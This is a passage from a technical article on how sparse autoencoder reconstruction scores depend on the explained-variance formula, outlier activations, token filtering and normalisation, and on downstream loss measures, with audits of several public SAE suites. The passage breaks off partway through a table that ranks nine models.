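Heimersheim encountered the difference between these formulas while testing whether k-means clustering, a much simpler method, could match SAEs. K-means chooses a fixed number of centres to minimise the squared distance from each activation to its nearest centre. It then reconstructs each activation as that centre, which makes it similar to an SAE with one active latent per token. If k-means explained as much variance as an SAE, a high score would be weak evidence that activations are sums of sparse features.

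The test used layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 coordinates. Using text cut into 128-token passages, Heimersheim fitted 4,096 or 16,384 cluster centres, matching the dictionary sizes of existing SAEs for those layers. The clustering scores came from new code, while the SAE scores came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAEs and their evaluation results. In the first version of the post, clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it.

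The readers Josh Engels and Adam Karvonen pointed out errors, and the discussion identified two. The clustering code had not subtracted the mean, so it computed the uncentred version. It also summed over tokens before dividing, whereas the Neuronpedia scores used FVU_B. Heimersheim then published K-means scores with and without the mean subtracted, for centres fitted on a million activations.

| Layer | Cluster centres | Mean not subtracted | Mean subtracted |
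|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| 3 | 16,384 | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 80.4% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 16,384 | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The last column runs from 72% to 87%, the same range as in the corrected post, so subtracting the mean accounts for the whole revision of the clustering scores. The uncentred FVU should equal the centred FVU multiplied by the variance's share of the average squared length, and that share should not depend on the number of centres. For both numbers of centres, the ratio of uncentred to centred FVU is 0.78 at layer 3 and 0.70 at layer 4. The mean therefore accounted for about 22% of the squared length at layer 3 and 30% at layer 4, which is why the correction was larger at layer 4. A reader who tried to replicate the first result got 60% with the mean subtracted and 72% with the original code. The unexplained fractions are 40% and 28%, which also give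 a ratio of 0.70.

Heimersheim nevertheless listed the missing mean as the minor error and the choice of formula as the major one, probably because correcting the formula changed the SAE scores. The clustering code already summed over tokens before dividing, so only the SAE scores had to change from FVU_B to FVU_A. After both corrections, the SAEs often explained more than 90% of the variance, and K-means was comparable to the plainest SAEs and worse than the better ones. Both errors had favoured clustering, since the missing mean raised its score and the formula lowered the SAE scores. The size of the formula's effect is unclear. Heimersheim called it "pretty large" in the summary of changes, but a footnote to the corrected post describes the numbers under the two formulas as "slightly different".

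The corrected post also includes a baseline that uses more than one unit per token. This baseline removes the leading principal components, then clusters what remains. With 100 components and 3,996 centres, it explained 94.1% of the variance at layer 3 and 86.0% at layer 4, roughly as much as the most basic SAEs. Heimersheim concluded that the corrected comparison was not evidence for or against SAEs, and warned that its SAEs might be weak.

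Outliers probably contributed to the gap between the formulas. In Delisle and Tan's data, PC1 accounted for 82% of the variance in this model's middle layer. A method that reconstructs the outliers well gets credit for most of that variance under FVU_A, but only a small gain from the shifted mean under FVU_B. SAE scores would therefore rise with a switch from FVU_B to FVU_A, as they seem to have done here.

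### Whether the per-token average is a mistake

The participants disagreed about whether FVU_B is a legitimate definition. Heimersheim considered it less principled than FVU_A. Neither Heimersheim nor a colleague, Lucius Bushnaq, could think of a natural quantity that it measures.

The post nevertheless treated the two as alternative definitions that an evaluator has to choose between. Another participant doubted that anyone had chosen FVU_B on purpose and considered it a bug, because the result is not a fraction of the variance, and a token close to the mean can have a denominator near zero and therefore an enormous ratio.

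One reader mistook the code for FVU_A because it sums the squared errors and the squared distances separately. Heimersheim replied that those sums run over the coordinates of one token, and that the code divides them before averaging over tokens.

The objection about small denominators is correct in principle, but outliers make the problem less likely. In the worked example, the outlier pulls the mean 8.8 units away from every ordinary token, so no token can have a squared distance from the mean below 78. The first objection is harder to answer. FVU_B is an average of relative errors, which is reasonable to report, but calling it "explained variance" is misleading.

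In practice the choice mattered less than one might expect. When Heimersheim plotted the two measures against each other for a number of SAEs, they were roughly proportional within a layer, with a different ratio at each layer. The post suggests a reason. If the size of an SAE's error has nothing to do with a token's distance from the mean, changing the weights of the tokens only rescales the result. Writing Dₙ for the squared distance of token n from the mean, one gets

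$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_B}{\mathrm{FVU}_A} \approx \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n D_n\right)\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{1}{D_n}\right)$$

The right-hand side depends only on the activations, so it is the same for every SAE at a given layer but changes from layer to layer. It equals 1 when all tokens are equally far from the mean and grows when a few are much farther away. In the worked example it is 56. The first two rows of the table both have this ratio because their errors are the same size at every token.

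The two measures are no longer proportional when SAEs differ in how well they reconstruct the outliers. In the fourth row of the table, where the SAE misses the displacement, the ratio drops from 56 to 0.18. The measures can even rank SAEs in opposite orders, as FVU_A places the SAE in the first row far above the one in the last row, while FVU_B places it below. The GPT-2 SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained without long activations are a real example, scoring −253% under FVU_A. Because outliers are so rare, the same failure would probably have lowered the score under FVU_B by no more than a few points.

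### Formulas in current software and papers

These details affect many published scores, because most researchers don't write their own evaluation code. SAELens is a widely used library for training and evaluating SAEs. SAEBench is a suite of tests, and Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* calls it the de facto standard. According to Heimersheim, SAELens and SAEBench both used FVU_B at the time of the K-means comparison, shortly before the SAEBench paper appeared, and Neuronpedia displayed the SAEBench results. Heimersheim also contacted the SAEBench developers about switching to FVU_A or offering both formulas.

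A SAEBench score therefore has to come with the version of the code that produced it. The documentation, SAEBench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, warns that the code will keep changing along with libraries such as SAELens, and offers a frozen version for reproducing the paper's results. Some later work suggests FVU_A. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, follow the SAEBench protocol and define explained variance as one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the mean squared distance from the mean. This is weak evidence about the software, since a paper's formula may not match the code that produced its numbers. It is safest to read older scores on Neuronpedia as FVU_B.

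Other papers don't fully specify the formula. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) defines its explained variance metric, taken from SAEBench, only as the fraction of variance that the reconstruction preserves. All four formulas fit that description. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) gives its main metric as Var(x − x̂)/Var(x). Since x is a vector, this could mean a ratio of summed variances or an average of one ratio per coordinate. The first reading gives 99.7% in the worked example and the second gives 70.3%. The gap would be smaller for the paper's own SAEs, which take their input from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Delisle and Tan found a PC1 share of 78% in the middle of that model, so the two readings of FVU could still differ by a factor of up to about four.

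Using the variance of the errors, as this formula does, also introduces a small change of its own. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, write it out in full:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(x_j)}$$

Adding a constant to the errors doesn't change their variance, so this formula leaves out any error that is the same at every token. If the SAE in the first row of the table also shifted all its reconstructions by 10 units in one direction, its explained variance would fall from 99.7% to 98.7% under FVU_A but stay at 99.7% under this formula. Training usually keeps the difference between the two scores small, because the decoder can adjust its offset until the average error is near zero. The difference can grow when the evaluation data contain outliers that the training data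 lacked.

Chaudhry and colleagues evaluate SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, one of the two layers in the K-means comparison, but they rescale every activation to the same length before applying the formula, which removes the outliers' extra weight. Their scores therefore can't be compared with the 86–87% for clustering.

The uncentred version is also used today, and Cagnetta and Acevedo call it explained variance "as is customary". When the data contain outliers, the choice of centre often matters little, because the outliers' variance can be far larger than the squared length of the mean. In the worked example, the two versions agree to within 0.01 percentage points. Once an evaluator excludes the outliers, as Cagnetta and Acevedo did, the mean can account for a much larger share of the remaining squared length. Their SAEs exceeded an uncentred score of 70% at every layer. If the mean accounted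 for 30% of the squared length, as it did at layer 4 of Pythia-70M, an uncentred score of 70% would correspond to a centred score of only 57%.

A formula can sum over tokens and look like FVU_A but use a different baseline. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) tests whether the latents active at earlier tokens help to reconstruct later ones. Its R² is one minus the ratio of the new squared error to the squared error of a standard SAE. A value of 0.1 means that the earlier latents removed a tenth of the standard SAE's error, which may be a very small part of the variance. Outliers affect this R² in the opposite way from FVU_A. If the standard SAE reconstructs them well, they contribute little to either sum of squared errors, but if it reconstructs them badly, as the Qwen3-8B SAEs did, they could determine almost the entire result.

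## Token filtering and normalisation in released dictionaries

Even when evaluators use the same formula, an SAE's reconstruction score depends on which tokens they include and whether they rescale the activations first. Developers of public SAE suites have made these choices differently, so outliers affect some published scores and not others.

### Four preprocessing choices

The simplest choice is to drop special tokens (the start marker, the end-of-text marker and padding). The earlier measurements showed that this works for Llama-3.1-8B when the input includes its start marker, but not when the marker is missing, or in models that also have outliers at later positions.

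The result also depends on how the evaluator finds the start marker. In Gemma-2-2B, Delisle and Tan measured a PC1 share of 77% on all tokens. Dropping the first position of each array lowered it only to 67%, while dropping the special tokens by name lowered it to 15%. With contexts of up to 512 tokens, dropping the first position did not change the share. The software probably padded short texts on the left, so the first position held padding and the start marker came later.

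A second choice is a length cutoff, which removes every token whose vector is longer than some multiple of the median length. It catches outliers anywhere in the text, but someone has to choose the multiple.

The third is to multiply the whole dataset by one constant c. This changes neither FVU nor PC1's share, because every squared length grows by the same factor:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert cx - c\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert cx - c\bar{x}\rVert^2} = \frac{c^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{c^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

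If developers scale all activations by the same factor, an outlier that was 100 times longer than its neighbours is still 100 times longer. They scale the data so that they can use the same training settings at every layer.

The fourth choice is to normalise each token, dividing every vector by its own length. An outlier then has the same length as any other token and loses its extra weight. (Whitening, a training method, rescales each direction instead of each token.)

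The table applies the four choices to the worked example, in which one token in 128 is displaced by 1,130 units and the SAE misses 30% of the squared content length at every token. The ordinary tokens are assumed to lie at zero along the outlier's direction.

| Preprocessing | Outlier direction's share of variance | Explained variance, displacement exact | Explained variance, displacement missing |
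|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% | 99.7% | −0.1% |
| One constant for all tokens | 99.0% | 99.7% | −0.1% |
| Outlier token removed | 0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Every token scaled to length one | 0.8% | 70.2% | 69.5% |

Either removing the outlier or normalising each token brings the score close to 70%, which is the share of the content that the SAE captures. Either method also hides the loss of the outlier almost completely.

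A single constant can still affect training. If a developer scales the activations to a mean squared length of one with the outlier included, the ordinary tokens in the example shrink from a length of 10 to about 0.1. In an SAE with a sparsity penalty, errors at those tokens would then have very little weight relative to the penalty. Removing the outliers before computing the constant is therefore safer.

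### Choices in five releases

Three of the five suites drop special tokens and scale activations by a single constant. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*. They trained on every token except start markers, end markers and padding, and scaled activations by a constant that set their mean squared length to one. After training, they adjusted the SAEs' weights so that users can feed in unscaled activations. They evaluated the SAEs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, excluding the same special tokens.

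For a few SAEs trained on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues wrapped each document in the model's chat format. They skipped the tokens that open the user's turn because these are the same in every document and have much longer activation vectors. The positions of these outliers in the template are known, so removing them doesn't require a cutoff on vector length.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers five sizes of Gemma 3. The paper describes training only where it differs from the first release, so the same special tokens were presumably excluded from training. It again uses one normalisation constant per layer and leaves special tokens out of the metrics.

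The 256 SAEs in *Llama Scope* were trained on activations from documents of up to 1,024 tokens, each preceded by a start token. *Llama Scope* excludes the activations at start and end tokens from training. Its normalisation formula multiplies every activation by the same constant, √d divided by the average activation norm over the dataset, although the text could be read as saying that each activation is rescaled to a norm of √d.

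Their evaluation is less clear. They computed the uncentred form of explained variance on 50 million held-out tokens, and they don't mention excluding any tokens from this evaluation. The published scores are between about 64% and 76% at the three residual-stream layers plotted in the paper. If start markers were included, a score that sums over tokens would probably be close to 100% if the SAEs reconstructed the markers well, and far lower if they didn't. The developers therefore either left the markers out or computed the ratio for each token and averaged the results.

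OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, are the only ones in this group with per-token normalisation. For each token, the developers subtracted the mean of its coordinates and scaled the result to length one. They did this before encoding and before computing errors, so training and the published scores both use normalised vectors. The normalisation is similar to the one GPT-2 applies to the residual stream at the input to each block. A user has to restore each token's original mean and length before putting a reconstruction back into the model.

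*Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's report on SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, describes removing activations of extreme length from the training data to keep the reconstruction objective stable. The team found these activations most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token, but the report gives no threshold. It covers training and uses such as steering but has no section on reconstruction quality, so readers cannot infer the threshold from an evaluation.

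### An audit of released dictionaries

Delisle and Tan tested six Qwen-Scope SAEs for Qwen3-8B, 44 checkpoints from the other four suites, and one released SAE for Pythia-160M. They used Wikipedia text, cut into 128-token passages for most of the tests. They estimated the mean and PC1 from 50,000 activations and scored each SAE on up to 100,000 others. They excluded special tokens for the Gemma and Llama suites, and measured errors on the normalised vectors for OpenAI's SAEs.

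The table gives the ratio of content FVU (the error outside PC1) to total FVU. A ratio of 1 means PC1 does not affect the score. A ratio of R means PC1 holds at least 1 − 1/R of the variance.

| Suite | Checkpoints | Median ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | 6 | 1.02 | 1.02–1.06 |
| OpenAI GPT-2, normalised | 2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope | 24 | 1.05 | 1.04–1.56 |
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 1.49 | – |
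| Gemma Scope 2 | 12 | 2.10 | 1.35–2.20 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | 6 | 98.8 | 4.0–220 |
| Qwen-Scope, longest tokens removed | 6 | 1.03 | 1.03–1.09 |

Judging by the first three medians, most published scores for these suites seem close to the content score. The Gemma Scope median, however, combines layers with different ratios. The ratio is about 1.05 at early and late layers, but 1.25 in the middle of Gemma-2-2B and 1.56 in the middle of Gemma-2-9B. Within each layer, it hardly changes with the dictionary's size or sparsity, as one would expect if it depends on the activations rather than the SAE.

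All 12 checkpoints from Gemma Scope 2 are for Gemma-3-1B, so the median of 2.1 may not hold for larger Gemma 3 models. Dropping special tokens was enough for Llama-3.1-8B but not for Gemma-3-1B, where PC1 still accounts for more than half of the variance at layers 7 and 13. One SAE at layer 7 explains 93.9% of the variance but leaves 13.0% of the content unexplained.

#### Text length in Pythia-160M

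The ratio for Pythia-160M depends heavily on text length. With the same SAE, Delisle and Tan obtained these results:

| Tokens per text | PC1 share | Explained variance | Content unexplained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 97.6% | 19.4% | 8.1 |
| 512 | 66.6% | 93.7% | 18.9% | 3.0 |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 88.1% | 17.8% | 1.5 |

Explained variance falls by almost ten points as the texts get longer, even though the SAE reconstructs the content slightly better. This matches the worked example, because first tokens make up a smaller share of longer texts. Dropping the first token of each text helped only partly, and the ratio at 128 tokens was still 5.0. The audit's figure of 1.49 comes from the longest texts, and the results for the other suites might also change with text length.

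Text length can also affect reconstruction error without outliers. Lieberum and colleagues removed special tokens and found that, in Gemma-2-9B, the error starts close to zero and rises quickly over the first few tokens. These SAEs therefore look better when evaluated on short texts than on long ones.

#### Qwen-Scope with and without filtering

Filtering out tokens with activation norms more than ten times the median removed about 0.8% of the data for Qwen3-8B. This is close to one token per 128-token passage, so most of the removed tokens were probably the first in their passage. The table shows the effect on the SAEs with 50 active latents.

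| Layer | Explained variance, all tokens | Content FVU, all tokens | Explained variance, filtered | Content FVU, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −2.1% | 178 | 76.0% | 0.25 |
| 18 | 77.5% | 20.8 | 67.1% | 0.34 |
| 30 | 92.6% | 0.30 | 71.7% | 0.31 |

Filtering raises explained variance by 78 points at layer 7 but lowers it by 10 points at layer 18 and by 21 at layer 30, so no fixed adjustment could correct an unfiltered score. At layers 7 and 18, the SAEs make large errors on the outliers, both along PC1 and in other directions. The total score at layer 18 is still respectable because the SAEs capture enough of the outliers' length, even though the error outside PC1 is about 21 times the content variance.

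#### Original and normalised space

OpenAI's SAEs show that the choice of space matters as much as the choice of tokens. For one GPT-2 dictionary, Delisle and Tan found a ratio of 1.03 on normalised vectors and 10.9 on the original vectors, so PC1 must hold at least 91% of the variance in the original space. Both ratios are correct, but the first measures errors in the vectors' directions, which are mostly what the next block uses, while the second gives much more weight to tokens with long vectors.

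Preprocessing can also create an apparent gap between two sets of SAEs. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, the Llama Scope SAEs explain 63% to 68% of the variance in the audit, while Delisle and Tan's own SAEs, scored with the start marker included, explain 99.2%. The unexplained content is 32% to 38% for Llama Scope and 26% for Delisle and Tan's SAEs, so most of the apparent gap comes from the start marker. Much of the rest may come from sparsity, since Delisle and Tan's SAEs use 64 active latents and Llama Scope's use about half as many.

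### Image models

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Outliers tend to fall on background patches, whose positions differ from image to image, so dropping a token at a fixed position, such as a start marker, does not remove them. One remedy is to add register tokens, which Darcet and colleagues introduced in 2024. These extra tokens do not correspond to any patch, and the model can use them to store intermediate results, so outliers can fall there instead of on patches.

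The extra token that Delisle and Tan added to DINOv2-base was a register. They tested four versions of the network: the original, one with 50 redirected neurons, one with 2 redirected neurons, and one trained with four registers from the start. They trained new SAEs for each version on patches from 512 small images, leaving out the registers.

| Version of DINOv2-base | Longest vector ÷ median | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU |
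|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.2 | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| 2 neurons redirected | 18.6 | 75.7% | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| 50 neurons redirected | 2.3 | 4.0% | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Trained with registers | 1.7 | 4.0% | 0.428 | 0.441 |

Training with registers has nearly the same effect on both scores as redirecting 50 neurons, while redirecting 2 neurons removes only part of the distortion. The registers act as a filter inside the model by moving the outliers to tokens that an evaluator can identify and exclude.

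In models without registers, the evaluator needs a length cutoff to identify outliers. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) studies SAEs for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and counts a patch as an outlier if its vector is longer than 60 in the smallest of three versions or 100 in the other two. Anyone can reproduce such a cutoff, but they have to set it again for each model.

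They also show why a patch's position cannot replace its length. They took two crops of each image, one patch apart, and compared how the model's attention was spread over the region the crops shared. In the smallest version of the model, turning one attention map into the other meant moving the attention by an average of 5.4 patches for outliers and 2.5 for other patches. The same patch can therefore be an outlier in one crop and ordinary in the other.

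Excluding outliers may lose more information in images than in text, because outliers in language models act largely as constants. Ro and colleagues describe earlier work which found that outlier patches lose local detail but carry information about the whole image, and that a classifier can do better with a single outlier patch than with an ordinary one. An SAE score for ordinary patches alone would not show whether the SAE preserves this information. An evaluator who states the outlier threshold can report FVU separately for outlier and ordinary patches.

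### The cost of filtering

A filtered score doesn't measure reconstruction of the excluded tokens, and SAEs that perform similarly on ordinary tokens can differ greatly on the excluded ones. In their GPT-2 experiment, Delisle and Tan removed the longest activations from the training data. They repeated this experiment on three other models. The table compares the SAEs trained without those activations with standard ones. The last column gives the difference in the model's prediction loss when the SAEs' reconstructions replace the original activations.

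| Model | Ordinary tokens: standard | Ordinary tokens: filtered training | All tokens: standard | All tokens: filtered training | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 87.1% | 87.2% | 99.1% | 92.0% | 0.31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98.6% | 98.3% | 99.96% | 68.5% | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 82.6% | 82.8% | 95.6% | −544% | 0.73 |

In Pythia and Gemma, as in GPT-2, SAEs trained with filtering score slightly better on ordinary tokens than SAEs trained without it. In all four models, the SAEs trained with filtering do more damage when a user inserts them at every token. A user can avoid most of this damage by keeping the original activations at the excluded tokens, but only if they know which tokens the developers excluded.

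Removing outliers from the test data is also not enough if the evaluator keeps the old mean. The 98.6% for Qwen-2.5-7B looks odd, since the same SAEs leave 27.8% of the content at those tokens unexplained. The mean in Delisle and Tan's formula comes from the training data, which included the outliers. As with the per-token formula, the SAE gets credit for reproducing the offset that they cause. If outliers make up a fraction p of the tokens and the rest lie at one point along PC1, the ratio of content to total FVU on the remaining tokens should be about

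$$1 + \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{w_1}{1-w_1}$$

With the shares Delisle and Tan report, this gives ratios of 1.44 for GPT-2, 1.75 for Pythia-1.4B and 18 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The measured ratios are 1.44, 1.78 and 20.6, so the old mean explains nearly all the remaining distortion. With a new mean, the score for Qwen-2.5-7B would be close to 72%. In the Qwen-Scope audit, Delisle and Tan also filtered the data used to compute the mean, and the ratio fell to about 1.03 at layers 7 and 18.

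The Qwen team did not state the cutoff used for Qwen-Scope, so Delisle and Tan had to guess it and tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. At layers 7 and 18, all three gave the same result. At layer 30, the outliers are between 10 and 20 times the median, so the highest cutoff removed none of them and left PC1's share at 75%. The SAEs at that layer reconstruct these outliers well, which suggests that the Qwen team's cutoff left them in the training data.

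Even a stated multiple can be ambiguous, because it may apply to length or to squared length. Cagnetta and Acevedo also used a factor of 20 for Qwen3-8B, but on squared length, which is about 4.5 times the median length. For the layer 30 SAE with 50 active latents, explained variance is 92.6% with a cutoff of 20 times the median length and 71.6% with a cutoff of 5 times, which is close to theirs.

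## What downstream loss detects and what it misses

FVU and its variants compare an activation vector with its reconstruction. Downstream loss tests measure how much worse the model's predictions get when reconstructions replace the original activations. An outlier then affects the result according to how much the model depends on it, regardless of the vector's length. However, the usual score assigns zero to such a bad baseline that even poor dictionaries can score above 0.9.

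### Splice cost, KL divergence and loss recovered

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text and measured in nats. Let H_orig be the loss of the untouched model, and H* the loss when SAE reconstructions replace the activations at one layer. The splice cost is the difference:

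$$\text{splice cost} = H^* - H_{\mathrm{orig}}$$

A cost of 0.1 nats means that the probability of the correct token falls by about 10% on (geometric) average.

Splice cost depends only on the correct token, whereas KL divergence compares all the probabilities. If P(y) is the untouched model's probability for token y and Q(y) is the probability after splicing, then

$$D(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

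averaged over positions. Suppose the model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and splicing changes these to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. If the first candidate is correct, the splice cost is zero but the KL divergence is 0.64 nats. The two measures would agree on average if real text followed the model's own probabilities.

Downstream loss and KL divergence can even move in opposite directions. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions lower the loss below that of the original model, while its KL divergence is about 4.5 times that of a TopK SAE with the same number of active latents. The paper attributes the higher divergence to sharper predictions, not to worse reconstruction. But sharper predictions still differ from the original model's, so KL divergence is the more relevant measure for anyone who wants to explain that model.

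Loss recovered rescales the splice cost. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it as

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0} = 1 - \frac{H^* - H_{\mathrm{orig}}}{H_0 - H_{\mathrm{orig}}}$$

where H₀ is the loss after zero ablation, which sets the whole activation vector to zero. The untouched model scores 1, and an SAE that does as much damage as zero ablation scores 0.

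### A score of 0.99 in Gemma-2-2B

Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives results for a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12, with 16,384 latents and about 80 active per token. The model's loss is 2.94 with the original activations, 3.05 with the SAE's reconstructions and 12.44 with the activations ablated, so loss recovered is 9.39/9.50, or 0.99. KL divergence is 0.10 with the SAE and 10.06 with ablation, so the same calculation also gives 0.99, although explained variance is only 0.75.

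The ablated loss is almost equal to ln 256,000, or 12.45, which is the loss from giving equal probability to all 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Gemma-2's blocks have no constant terms, so a zero vector stays zero through the remaining layers and every token gets the same probability. A score of 0 therefore corresponds to predictions that don't reflect how common each token is.

With a baseline this bad, large differences between dictionaries become small differences in score. The table shows the scores that other loss increases from splicing would give in the same model.

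| Splice cost (nats) | Loss recovered | Average probability of the correct token, relative to the untouched model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.995 | 95% |
| 0.11 | 0.988 | 90% |
| 0.22 | 0.977 | 80% |
| 0.50 | 0.947 | 61% |
| 1.00 | 0.895 | 37% |

A score rounded to 0.99 can correspond to any increase in loss from about 0.05 to 0.14 nats. An SAE that raised the loss by 0.8 nats when spliced into the model would still score about 0.92, although it would cut the probability of the correct token to 45% of its original value on average. Delisle and Tan measured an increase of only 0.09 nats for their own SAE in this model.

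OpenAI's largest SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on this scale. According to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the loss with this SAE in place matched that expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The paper presents this comparison as the better measure, but using it requires knowing how loss falls with compute in the model's family, which outsiders rarely know.

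### What zero ablation removes

Zero ablation removes both the content of the activations and the massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the massive activations separately by changing only those, at the layer where they first appear. In LLaMA2-7B, setting four of them to zero raised perplexity from 5.47 to a value too large for the software to represent. Average accuracy on five reasoning and question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm, and setting the massive ones to their averages left accuracy at 68.94%.

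Zeroing two coordinates of the first token's vector raised LLaMA2-13B's perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by about 7.1 nats. Guessing uniformly among the model's 32,000 tokens, which uses no information about the text, would raise it by 8.8 nats, so zeroing the two coordinates does about four-fifths as much damage. This is probably because the first token stops working as an attention sink. Heads that had put their spare attention there now spread it over other tokens, and the error affects every later prediction.

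Other models depend much less on these values. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models, this time with the start marker included. The last column of the table shows the loss recovered that a reconstruction would score if it were perfect except for the missing massive activations. We calculated it from the paper's perplexities on Wikipedia text, with uniform guessing as the baseline.

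| Model | Original perplexity | Massive activations set to zero | Rise in loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 15.5 | −0.76 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 7.5 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.7 | 2.5 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

In all four models, setting the massive activations to their averages restored the original perplexity. In GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, even setting them to zero changed perplexity by less than 1%. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would be sensitive.

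Downstream loss detects missing outliers well when the model needs them. It distinguishes Mistral-7B, where omitting them is catastrophic, from Gemma-2-9B, where it hardly matters. Explained variance penalises a missing outlier whether or not the model relies on it, though the per-token formula hardly penalises it at all.

### Gentler baselines

Activations can be replaced with a mean instead of zero, but "mean ablation" can refer to several different edits. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced each massive activation with its own average value, which preserves it. Mean ablation of a whole layer replaces the activations at every token with the same average vector. If one token in 128 is an outlier, that average contains only 1/128 of its displacement, so the edit removes the outlier almost as completely as zeroing does.

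In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) replaced massive activations in the output of feed-forward blocks with the mean of all the values around them. Perplexity in Qwen2.5-7B rose from 6.5 to about 71,200, nearly the same as when they used zeros, while in GPT-2 it rose only from 14.80 to 14.84. An evaluator who uses a mean baseline has to state which values the mean is taken over.

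Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that replacing a value in a model deletes information about the input and may also insert false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they use the constant that gives the lowest loss as the replacement. They tested this on GPT-2's attention heads and feed-forward blocks, using sentences where the model has to supply a name. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing the value with zero and 33% as much as using the mean, so most of the harm from zeroing came from spoofing.

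The improvement would be smaller for a whole residual stream. If every token has the same vector, the model has no information about the text and can do no better than predict tokens by their overall frequency. If that gave a loss of 7 nats in Gemma-2-2B, the SAE on Neuronpedia would score 0.97 instead of 0.99. A better baseline only slightly reduces the compression of scores near 1, so it is clearer to report the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE, in nats, next to the original loss.

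### Why loss and variance weight errors differently

Write δ = x̂ − x for the change that an SAE makes to one activation. If δ is small, the change in loss is approximately

$$L(\hat{x}) - L(x) \approx g \cdot \delta, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x)$$

where the gradient g describes how sensitive the loss is to each direction. Squared error gives all directions the same weight. Suppose the gradient is 0.001 nats per unit in one direction and 0.2 in another. An error of 10 units in the first costs 0.01 nats, and an error of 0.5 units in the second costs 0.1. The second error does ten times the damage, although its square is 400 times smaller.

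Normalisation adds a further difference. Suppose the rest of the model read only the direction of x, so that L(cx) = L(x) for every positive c. Differentiating with respect to c and with respect to x gives

$$g \cdot x = 0, \qquad \nabla L(cx) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla L(x)$$

The first equation means that a small error in the length of a token's vector has no effect. The second means that an error of a given size has a hundredth of the effect if the vector is a hundred times longer, whereas FVU counts the error equally in both cases. Real transformers follow these equations only approximately.

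The linear approximation also fails for large changes, such as the removal of a massive activation. Even for small errors, g · δ can be positive or negative, and it averages to about zero if the errors are unrelated to the gradient. The remaining change in loss grows with the square of the error, so loss and squared error can still be closely correlated. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports a clean power law between squared error and both KL divergence and the increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction, for SAEs of different sizes with the same sparsity. Those SAEs used activations scaled to length one, so outliers could not dominate the squared error.

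### Rankings across models

When outliers dominate, the measures rank models very differently. Delisle and Tan measured how much loss increased when they spliced in an SAE's reconstructions, testing one SAE in each of nine models on 256 sequences per model. Here are the increases, with each model's rank from best (1) to worst (9) on three measures.

| Model | Splice cost (nats) | Rank by splice cost | Rank by explained variance | Rank by content FVU |
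|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.080 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-2 | 0.081 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.089 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.089 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.108 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.115 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
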